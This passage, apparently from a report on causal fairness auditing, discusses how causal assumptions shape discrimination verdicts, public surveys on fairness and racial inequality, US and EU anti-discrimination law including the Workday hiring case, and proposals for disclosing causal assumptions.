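| Graph | Do loan officers respond to an applicant's sex, or only to finances? | An experiment with applications that differ only in the applicant's sex |
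| Effect size | Does being a woman lower the odds of approval by a third, or hardly at all? | More applications, or a larger experiment |
| Missing variables | Do men and women differ in job security, which nobody recorded? | New data, or a calculation of how strong the missing factor would have to be |
| Values | May a lender count low savings against women whose employers underpaid them? | Moral, legal or political argument |

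Most reanalyses vary only one or two of these. Kilbertus and colleagues keep the graph fixed and vary the hidden confounding, while Valério and colleagues vary the graph and assume no hidden confounding. A result can look stable in either analysis and still depend heavily on whatever the researchers held fixed.

Reanalysis can reveal that a dispute is about values, but it cannot settle the dispute. If two auditors still disagree after adopting the same graph, effect sizes and missing variables, they must disagree about which paths are permissible. In the earlier hiring example, the three auditors agreed on every number but reached different verdicts because they labeled education differently.

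### When an auditor can rule out a rival model

Time order is often the strongest reason to exclude a model. It counts against an arrow from occupation to sex in the Adult data and against treating diabetes as a cause of a patient's sex. It is less decisive for attributes that people can change, such as religion.

An auditor can also reject a graph that predicts the wrong pattern of independence. If a graph has no path between sex and income, but the two are strongly associated in a large, representative sample, the graph is wrong. This test cannot distinguish between graphs that predict the same pattern, however large the sample. Predictive accuracy may not help either, as the German Credit test shows.

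Experiments can distinguish between causal models that fit the same records. If employers call back fewer applicants when a researcher changes only the name, a causal graph with no path from name to callback is wrong. When the rival model includes a hidden confounder, the auditor can compare how strong the confounder would have to be to change the verdict with the strength of a recorded factor, as Gaebler and colleagues did in their study of prosecutors.

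Several models will often pass these tests, and Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for deciding which of them are plausible enough to include. An auditor who includes too few can make a fragile verdict look stable. Including every conceivable model can make any verdict look fragile, and a company might do this to cast doubt on an unfavorable one.

### What the benchmark datasets cannot show

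The Adult, German Credit and heart failure data are convenient because they are public and small, but none comes from an audit of a known decision-maker. The outcome in Adult is a person's income, which no single employer or official decides, and the outcome in the heart failure data is death. German Credit concerns lending, but Fawkes and colleagues point out that a bank observes defaults only among people it has lent to, and that its own credit limits affect who defaults.

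The researchers also chose models that were likely to differ. Álvarez removed an arrow whose importance was easy to understand, to check that the method worked. Such tests prove that changing the model can alter decisions or estimates, but they do not show how often this happens when experts defend competing models of a real institution. Measuring that would require reanalyzing a collection of real audits, each under models that informed critics had proposed.

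Some disputes over past decisions come closer to this standard. In the debate over police use of force in New York, for example, Fryer and his critics analyzed records of millions of real stops, and their results differed largely because of an assumption about whom officers would have stopped.

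## Surveys: what people believe about causes and personal control

In a reanalysis, researchers choose which causal models to compare. People affected by decisions also have beliefs about causes, and surveys show how those beliefs relate to what people consider fair.

### What may a risk score take into account?

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a program that helps judges in Broward County, Florida, decide which defendants to release on bail. ProPublica and Northpointe had argued over the program's scores. Of the respondents, 196 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The other 380 came from a survey firm whose sample roughly matched the US population in sex, education and politics.

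Respondents considered ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, such as drug use and school grades. They rated each kind on a seven-point scale for how fair it was to use and whether it had each of eight properties. The researchers estimated how much one extra point on a property multiplied the odds that a respondent would call the information fair to use.

| Property | Statement | Effect on the odds of "fair" |
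|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | It can cause a defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | It is possible to assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| Personal control | A person can change it by making a choice | × 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| Privacy | It is private | × 0.95 |
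| Causes disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to consider the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% said the same of the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% of education and behavior at school. They were most evenly divided over personality, which 46% thought fair to use and 44% unfair. The other sample ranked the ten items similarly but agreed less.

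Using only the eight property ratings, a statistical model correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgments and 87% of the other sample's. Always guessing "fair" or "neutral" would have matched 57% of the workers' judgments. The model gives each property the same weight for everyone, yet it was at least 80% accurate for more than 85% of the workers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that most people reason about fairness in a similar way but start from different beliefs about the facts.

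Respondents disagreed most about causes. For all ten items of information, they agreed little on whether the information causes bail breaches, whether people can control it and whether using it creates a vicious cycle. They agreed even less on the two properties that concern protected groups. When the researchers trained their model on some of the respondents and applied it to the rest, the fairness judgments it predicted were about as divided as the real ones. Differences in how respondents rated the properties were therefore enough to reproduce much of the disagreement about fairness.

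The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how many of a defendant's friends have ever been arrested. One survey respondent may believe that people choose their friends and that criminal friends lead them into crime, while another may believe that the answer mostly reflects how heavily the police patrol a neighborhood. These respondents could disagree about whether the question is fair even if they shared every moral principle.

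This interpretation assumes that the property ratings are factual beliefs, which is doubtful for relevance. In the model, raising a rating from the bottom to the top of the scale multiplies the odds of "fair" by about 227 for relevance, but by only 2.7 for personal control. Someone who thinks a judge should not hold a father's arrest against his son may call the arrest irrelevant for that reason, even if it helps to predict re-offending. The relevance ratings would then reflect some of the moral disagreement as well as factual beliefs.

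The same problem could make personal control look less important than it is. If people consider a fact irrelevant because nobody chose it, relevance is a mediator between control and fairness, and adjusting for relevance removes part of control's effect. The weak results for protected groups are also poor evidence that people don't care about discrimination, since none of the ten items was race or sex.

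The survey covers a single bail scenario in one country, and the researchers expect the results to differ elsewhere. Other research would not easily show how. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice.

### Is it unfair to penalize what people cannot control?

The question about personal control comes from luck egalitarianism, a family of philosophical theories. Under these theories, people should bear the consequences of their voluntary choices, such as losing a bet (option luck), but should not suffer for circumstances they did not choose, such as being born to poor parents (brute luck). Nobody chooses their race, so under these theories a disadvantage caused by race is unfair.

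To apply this principle, an auditor has to establish two causal claims, one about what caused the disadvantage and one about whether the person could have changed that cause. Even if both claims are correct, the result would not always match common views about what decision-makers may consider.

| | Decision-makers may usually consider it | The law usually protects it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot change it | An airline pilot's poor eyesight | Race |
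| People can change it | Missed loan payments | Religion |

Poor eyesight is a problem for the principle because an airline may reject a pilot for it even if the pilot did nothing to cause it. A luck egalitarian can reply that society should compensate the pilot in some other way. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a lack of control does not by itself make the airline's decision unfair.

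Religion is the opposite case. Many Americans change their religion, yet few people would tell a rejected job applicant that she should have converted. Even if people cannot choose their beliefs at will, they can choose whether to attend services or wear religious clothing, and rejecting someone for doing so still looks like religious discrimination. A more convincing reason to protect religion is that changing it can mean losing one's community and deepest commitments, so nobody can reasonably expect people to do it. But this reason depends on the idea that people should be free to choose their religion, not that they lack control over it.

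A further difficulty is that choices have causes too. A borrower may miss payments through a lack of self-discipline, which may come from a chaotic childhood:

Upbringing → Self-discipline → Missed payments

If any unchosen cause excuses the borrower, hardly anyone is responsible for anything, but if only the most recent cause counts, a person's background never matters. The causal graph does not determine where responsibility begins, so people who agree that upbringing influenced women's choices at Berkeley can still disagree about whether those choices excuse the university.

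The survey results also suggest that people do not judge fairness by control alone. Students have some control over their grades and none over whether their parents commit crimes, but the Mechanical Turk workers gave school records a slightly lower average fairness rating (2.70) than the criminal history of family and friends (2.78).

Evidence can settle some disputes about what people can control. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how often a defendant has trouble paying bills. An auditor could check whether such trouble usually follows a job loss or a change in spending.

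### How Americans explain racial inequality

The General Social Survey, which has tracked US public opinion since 1972, includes questions about why Black Americans on average have worse jobs, income and housing than white Americans. Respondents answer yes or no to each explanation. The variable *racdif1* covers discrimination, *racdif3* covers the chance to get an education, *racdif4* covers motivation or willpower, and *racdif5*, new in 2024, covers upbringing. The table gives the unweighted share who said yes among those who answered yes or no.

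| Explanation | 1977 | 2014 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly discrimination | 41% | 35% | 48% | 57% | 49% |
| Too little chance for education | 51% | 44% | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Too little motivation or willpower | 66% | 45% | 38% | 26% | 30% |
| Mainly upbringing | – | – | – | – | 62% |

The share who blame a lack of motivation has fallen from two-thirds to less than a third, the largest long-term change. The share who see discrimination as the main cause rose sharply after 2014 and has fallen since 2021.

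*Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities* (Morgan, 2022) reports that between 2014 and 2018, 7% of white respondents and 13% of Black respondents answered yes to a separate question on whether Black people have less inborn ability to learn. In the same years, 40% of white respondents, including about half of white Republicans, and 43% of Black respondents blamed a lack of motivation.

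Some of the recent change may come from a change in how the survey was conducted. It relied on face-to-face interviews until 2018, moved online in 2021 and has since used a mixture of methods. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* warns that this could account for some differences from earlier years. The switch cannot explain the changes between 2014 and 2018, when the share who saw discrimination as the main cause rose by 13 points. Morgan notes that most opinion researchers expect people to understate their prejudices to an interviewer. If people do this, moving online should have increased the share who blamed motivation, but that share fell. The new methods may still have changed who took part.

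A person can accept more than one of these explanations, whereas two causal graphs can contradict each other. In the 2024 survey, 1,074 people were asked the questions. Of these, 494 said the differences were mainly due to discrimination and 631 said they were mainly due to upbringing, so at least 51 people said both.

Respondents can also give different answers while believing the same causal story. Suppose two people think discrimination kept Black families in districts with poor schools, and that poor schooling now lowers their children's earnings. One says yes to discrimination because it came first, while the other says yes only to education because it is more recent. The survey would record a disagreement, although both would draw the same causal graph. Respondents can also give the same answer while believing different stories. Someone who blames motivation may think that people are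 free to try harder, or that years of rejection have discouraged them. These views have opposite implications for personal control, but the question does not distinguish them.

People can also believe that discrimination exists without believing that it explains the gap. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), 74% of respondents said that Black people face at least some discrimination, down from 80% a year earlier. The share fell from 66% to 54% among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats.

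### Do beliefs about causes affect what people support?

People who blame discrimination for racial gaps may favor policies to reduce those gaps because of that belief, or they may favor the policies first and then accept an explanation that supports them. A survey that measures both at the same time cannot easily distinguish these possibilities.

In *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2021) ran a survey experiment with Black and white Americans, including teenagers aged 13 to 17. Respondents disagreed more about the causes of racial gaps than about their size, and their beliefs about causes were the best predictor of which policies they supported. White Republicans tended to blame individual decisions or a lack of effort, while Black respondents and white Democrats tended to blame slavery, racism and discrimination. Teenagers'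 views already differed in line with their parents' politics.

The researchers then showed some respondents one of three videos, which covered the history of the earnings gap, compared the social mobility of Black and white children, or explained the causes and consequences of systemic racism. The first two changed what people believed about the size of the gaps but not which policies they supported. Overall, the third increased support for policies to reduce the gaps. Support rose among white Democrats, but the effects were much weaker and sometimes opposite among white Republicans, some of whom considered the video biased.

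The researchers controlled who saw which video, so their results are better evidence than a correlation would be that explanations can change people's policy views. However, a video about systemic racism may also arouse sympathy or make a moral case, so the change may not come entirely from new beliefs about causes. The reaction among white Republicans suggests that an auditor's causal explanation may persuade only readers who already trust its source.

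None of these surveys can show which explanation of racial inequality is true. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of Americans who mainly blamed discrimination fell by 8 points. Gaps in jobs, income and housing developed over generations, so their causes are unlikely to have changed that much in three years. Most respondents also have no way to observe how employers and lenders treat other people. A résumé experiment in which employers favor applicants with white-sounding names is evidence of discrimination, no matter how many people doubt that discrimination exists.

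Opinions can be evidence when they are part of the causal process. Morgan reports that 31% of white respondents rated Black people as lazier than white people. If recruiters share this stereotype, it might explain some of the gap in callbacks. To test that, a researcher would need to measure recruiters' beliefs and compare them with those recruiters' decisions.

### What people mean by "because of"

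Surveys are more direct evidence of what words mean, since a word's ordinary meaning depends on how people use it. This matters for laws that prohibit treating someone badly "because of" race or sex. According to *The Causation Canon* (Sperino, 2023), the US Supreme Court now presumes that causal language in a statute requires but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the cause.

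*Ordinary Causation* (Macleod, 2019) tested whether the public understands such language the way the Court does. A nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service applied the disputed wording from several laws, including Title VII, which prohibits employment discrimination. Their answers contradicted the Court's view that "because of" ordinarily requires but-for causation. Some of the standards the Court had rejected came closer to how people used the words.

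The difference is clearest when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a manager never promotes women and never promotes anyone who misses a sales target. He turns down a woman who missed hers. The manager would also have turned down a man with the same sales, so her sex was not a but-for cause. Yet someone could naturally say that he rejected her both because she was a woman and because she missed her target.

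Counterfactual fairness has the same limitation in an individual case. If this woman's sex did not affect her sales, changing it in the model would not change the decision, so the manager's treatment of her would pass the test. The bias would appear only in decisions about women who met the target. An auditor who reports that the woman "was not rejected because of her sex" could mislead readers who use the phrase more broadly. It would be clearer to report that the manager counted her sex against her but would also have rejected a man with the same sales.

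## Legal cases and rules: how causal claims of discrimination are tested

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that applies to everyone but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that result. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits both.

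In a disparate treatment case, the supposed cause is the worker's race or sex, and the effect is a decision about that worker. In a disparate impact case, the supposed cause is the practice, and the effect is the disparity:

Effect of the practice = gap with the practice − gap without it

The employer in the earlier example required a diploma for promotion and promoted 30 of 100 white workers and 10 of 100 Black workers. If it would have promoted 20 from each group without the requirement, the requirement caused the whole 20-point gap. If supervisors would still have chosen 26 white and 14 Black workers, the requirement caused only 8 points of the gap, and the workers would need to challenge the supervisors' choices to address the other 12. Because only the practice changes in this comparison, a court does not have to decide whether race itself can be a cause.

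### How the burden of proof shifts

Courts divide disparate treatment and disparate impact cases into steps, so that each side has to answer the other's explanation. The Supreme Court set out the steps for disparate treatment in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), and Congress wrote those for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

| Step | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
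| 1. Worker | Rule out the most common innocent explanations, for example by showing that she was qualified and that the employer kept looking after rejecting her | Identify a practice and prove that it causes a disparity |
| 2. Employer | Offer evidence of a legitimate reason | Prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business |
| 3. Worker | Prove that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination | Show that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative |

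In a disparate impact case, the employer has to persuade the court that the practice is justified. The employer's task is much easier in a disparate treatment case, where it only has to present evidence of a reason other than discrimination, and the worker still has to persuade the court that discrimination was the real reason.

Disproving the employer's explanation may not be enough to prove discrimination. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a Black correctional officer convinced the trial judge that his employer had given false reasons for firing him. The judge still ruled against him because his supervisors might have acted out of personal hostility. The Supreme Court held that a court may infer discrimination from a false explanation but does not have to. In Pollock's terms, the officer had removed the grounds for believing his employer but had not proved that the employer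 discriminated.

### What a critic of a regression has to show

*Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) is the leading Supreme Court case on omitted variables. North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service had employed Black and white staff in separate branches and paid the Black staff less. It merged the branches in 1965, but a pay gap remained. The plaintiffs presented a regression showing that, in 1975, Black employees earned $395 a year less than white employees with the same education, job title and length of service.

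An appeals court rejected the regression because it left out other measurable influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that leaving out a variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. The Service had listed other factors that affect salaries but had not tried to show that accounting for them made the pay gap disappear.

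The dispute over counties illustrates what such a showing requires. A county's pay level can explain a racial gap only if Black and white employees tend to work in different counties:

Gap explained = difference in pay between counties × difference in the share of each group working in low-paying counties

If low-paying counties paid $1,000 less, county differences would fully explain the $395 pay gap only if Black employees were 39.5 percentage points more likely than white employees to work in those counties. The Court pointed to evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in counties that contributed little to salaries. A critic therefore has to link the missing variable to both pay and race. The experts in the Harvard case also reported how adding or removing disputed variables changed their results.

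The Court noted in *Bazemore* that some regressions could be too incomplete to be relevant. In *Bickerstaff v. Vassar College* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a regression that omitted major factors.

Better statistics may also be legally insufficient. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After controlling for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him, five to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, as his constitutional claim required. An average across cases could not establish what his jury would have done if the victim had not been white.

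### Four statements of the causal test

Researchers on causal fairness often quote *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), and Judea Pearl used it to motivate his definition of a direct effect. In that case, a federal appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". This closely resembles an attribute swap. But the decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the court was explaining why a worker can prove discrimination even if the employer replaced her with someone of the same race, not choosing between causal models. The quoted sentence also does not specify what counts as "everything else".

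In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether employers had violated Title VII by firing workers for being gay or transgender. The firings would be illegal if sex was a but-for cause of them. One example is an employer firing a man for being attracted to men.

| Hypothetical worker | What changes | Would the employer fire her? | Is sex a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
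| A woman attracted to men | Sex | No | Yes |
| A woman attracted to women | Sex and the sex of the people she is attracted to | Yes | No |

The majority chose the comparison in the top row, while dissenting justices defended the one below it. The majority also reasoned that an employer who fires gay men and lesbians alike discriminates against both, since Title VII protects individuals. It did not require sex to be the only or main cause, because an event can have several but-for causes, as when a collision happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal. An employer therefore cannot defeat a claim merely by pointing to a second reason. This reasoning does not address critics' doubt that anyone can change a person's sex while leaving everything else the same.

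Title VII also has a more lenient rule, which Congress added in 1991. A worker can establish a violation by proving that race, color, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other motives. Under this rule, the woman whose manager never promotes women can win even though she missed her sales target. If the manager then proves that he would have turned her down anyway, the court can still declare that he broke the law and order him to stop, but it cannot award her damages or the promotion.

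The rule does not apply to every discrimination law. If the manager's prejudice had been about age, she would have lost, because the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that the federal age discrimination law requires but-for causation. Two workers with identical evidence can therefore get different verdicts because one alleges sex discrimination and the other alleges age discrimination.

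A disparate impact claim requires a causal link between a practice and a disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a fair housing group complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas around Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but that a plaintiff who relies on a statistical disparity must identify a policy that caused it. When the case went back to the trial court, the group lost because it had not identified such a policy.

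None of these tests requires a court to establish why sex or race predicts something a decision-maker wants to know. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, a law article about constitutional limits on the state, argues that courts should establish why. Under its proposal, courts would presume that the state may not use sex as a proxy if past injustice probably explains the correlation. Courts would then decide which causal paths are legally permissible, but they would have to choose between long causal histories that may be impossible to distinguish using the available records, as at Berkeley.

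### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued on April 23, 2025, directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect depends on whether people can sue without an agency's help.

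| Agency | Change | Can individuals still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Withdrew guidance in 2025 | Yes, because Congress wrote it into Title VII |
| Housing and Urban Development | Proposed removing its rules in January 2026 | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Removed it from lending rules, effective July 21, 2026 | Uncertain |
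| Justice, Transportation and Education | Removed provisions from their civil rights rules between December 2025 and July 2026 | No |

The bottom row covers Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programs. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the agencies could enforce the disparate impact rules. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) dates the Justice Department's change to December 9, 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) covers the Transportation Department's change. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department had mainly used the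 standard to examine school discipline. If a district suspends Black students more often, their parents can no longer ask the department to investigate unless they allege intentional discrimination.

The federal housing department's rules require the person complaining to prove that a practice caused a disparity or predictably will cause it. The department described them poorly when, in proposing to remove them, it objected that they presume unlawful discrimination whenever "any variance in outcomes exists" (HUD, 2026).

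The lending rule is harder to assess. A memo from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Fair housing groups sued over the rule in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the rule also makes it harder to claim that a lender discouraged people from applying.

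Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent US lawsuit over automated hiring shows how much depends on whether a rejection is traced to the software or to the employer using it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software that Workday sells to employers, and he says every employer rejected him. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces and that it therefore learns their biases. They also argue that Morehouse College,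 a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have signaled his race. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers decide whom to reject.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. According to the order, the plaintiffs will have to prove a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal relationship between the two, but at that early stage they only had to make substantial allegations.

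The two sides disagree about which outcome matters:

Age → Résumé → Workday's score → Employer's decision

Workday focuses on the last step, the employer's decision, which differs between employers. The court focuses on the score, reasoning that a biased recommendation would make older applicants "compete on unequal footing" however much weight an employer gave it. Thousands of applicants can share one causal claim if the outcome is the score, but each may need a separate investigation if the outcome is the employer's decision.

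On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject broader classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyze age because the data obtained for the lawsuit do not include it. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

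Comparing employers with and without the feature is a reasonable way to look for its effect, but applicants' reports are too crude to reveal it. Suppose employers without the feature advance 4% of both older and younger applicants, while employers with it advance 3% of older applicants and 5% of younger ones. An older person who sends 100 applications to each kind of employer would expect four positive replies from those without the feature and three from those with it, and could easily describe both results as constant rejection. Yet at employers with the feature, older applicants are only 60% as likely to advance as younger ones. Detecting this gap requires data on both age groups. Even with that data, employers who choose the feature may differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would provide stronger evidence.

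The judge has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, the court has not decided whether Workday's software causes a disparity.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, approaches automated hiring differently. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main figure is

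Impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability, so it would not help with most of Mobley's age claim.

The law neither sets a minimum ratio nor requires the auditor to explain a low one. For the 1973 Berkeley admissions, the calculation gives women a ratio of about 0.80 across the whole university (35% divided by 44%). But in department A, women were admitted at a higher rate than men, which gives men a ratio of 0.76 (62% divided by 82%).

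The same reversal could happen in a hiring audit, because the city allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use a tool. A candidate who suspects this cannot check it from the published summary, which does not break the results down by job or qualification. The ratios are still useful as a first screen, since a very low one can help applicants and regulators decide what to investigate. But an employer does not admit discrimination by publishing a low ratio or rule it out by publishing one near 1.

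Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports daily penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticized how the city enforced the law. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, that prevents employers from defending against discrimination claims by arguing that AI, rather than a manager, made the decision.

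### European discrimination law and the AI Act

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. The words "would be" allow a court to use a hypothetical comparison. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

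EU law differs from US law mainly in the burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned 6.85% less than men on average, and employees could not tell how the company calculated their pay supplements. The European Court of Justice required the employer to show that its system did not discriminate. Secrecy thus counted against the employer, whereas the plaintiffs in *Inclusive Communities* lost because they could not identify the responsible policy. Title VII has a partial exception to this requirement, which lets workers challenge a whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

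European claimants may still struggle to find enough facts to shift the burden of proof. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant for a software job wanted to see the file of the person the company had hired. The Court held that she had no right to it, but that a judge could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) argues that opaque AI systems worsen this problem, because claimants cannot discover how a system connects, say, an address with ethnicity. The paper suggests that experts use causal discovery to draft a graph, correct it and decide which mediators are legitimate. A claimant without the underlying records could not test the experts' work. In 2022, the European Commission proposed rules that would have let courts order disclosure about AI systems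 and sometimes presume a causal link, but it withdrew them in 2025.

Data protection law provides some help. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and suggested that the explanation could describe how different data would have changed the result. She might learn that a higher income would have got her the contract, but not whether the system rejects women more often than men with the same income.

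The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and document how the systems work. The Act does not require a causal graph or equal selection rates. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. Because this right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

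### Who can dispute a causal account?

To challenge an auditor's explanation, people need a forum for their objection and data to support it, but few rules provide both.

| Rule | Where an affected person can object | Data available to that person | Who must prove what caused the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Court | The employer's relevant records, once the case reaches disclosure | Mainly the worker |
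| New York City's audit law | Complaint to the city | Published ratios | Nobody |
| EU discrimination law | Court | No general right to the employer's records | The employer, once the facts suggest discrimination |
| EU data protection law | Regulator or court | The person's own data and an explanation of the automated decision | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Complaint to a regulator | An explanation of the system's role | Nobody |

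A Title VII lawsuit offers the best chance to test a causal account, because both sides' experts can analyze the same records and question each other's choice of variables. It is also slow and expensive. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and according to the company, the data his side has obtained still do not include applicants' ages. EU discrimination law gives claimants a more favorable burden of proof but less access to evidence, so it works best when a disparity is already public.

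An applicant's right to her own data cannot fill this gap. A rejected applicant who obtains her complete file can check it for errors and perhaps learn which facts lowered her score, but she would need the other applicants' files to find out whether a confounder explains the difference between men and women. The AI Act gives some of this access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights. They can request a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is insufficient, ask a regulator to organize tests. An applicant who distrusts an audit would have to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

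## Procedures for stating causal assumptions and letting others challenge them

A critic with full access to an employer's records still cannot dispute an auditor's causal claim without knowing what the auditor assumed. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 29 teams used the same records to study whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Their estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of light-skinned players. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship.

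The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Some of that variety may arise because the question has at least two meanings. An analyst who wants to know whether referees punish the same conduct differently should probably control for playing position, because defenders tend to get more red cards, but one who wants to know whether dark-skinned players get more red cards should not. A reader who saw only one team's estimate would need to know which question the team had answered.

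### What an auditor should disclose

Suppose a delivery company is hiring dispatchers, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Recruiters phone all the applicants, note whether they can work nights, and then interview 400 of the men and 300 of the women. An auditor concludes that the recruiters did not discriminate, because men and women with the same noted availability had the same chance of an interview. To challenge this, a critic needs to know:

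- The exact question. Whether recruiters treated equally available men and women alike is a different question from whether being a woman lowered an applicant's chances, which includes any effect of sex on availability.
- The causal graph, and the auditor's reason for each disputed arrow.
- The variables the auditor left out, such as what applicants actually said on the phone.
- How the auditor assigned people to groups. If the auditor guessed applicants' sex from their first names and got 10% of each sex wrong, the 10-point gap in interview rates would appear to be only 8 points.
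- Which paths the auditor treated as permissible, and who made that judgment.
- What the result would be under other defensible graphs.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) argues that drawing causal assumptions as a graph could help people without technical training scrutinize them. This scrutiny matters most for assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

### Causal humility and Causal Cards

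Zanna and colleagues propose a principle they call causal humility, which is that a fairness claim should carry no more weight than its causal evidence supports. They worry that qualifications disappear as a finding moves from analysts to managers. The principle has four requirements:

1. Disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
2. Keep the claim open to challenge from other defensible causal accounts.
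3. Accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and explain what is unresolved, why it matters and what evidence would help.
4. Match the strength of the claim, and the action based on it, to the evidence and the stakes.

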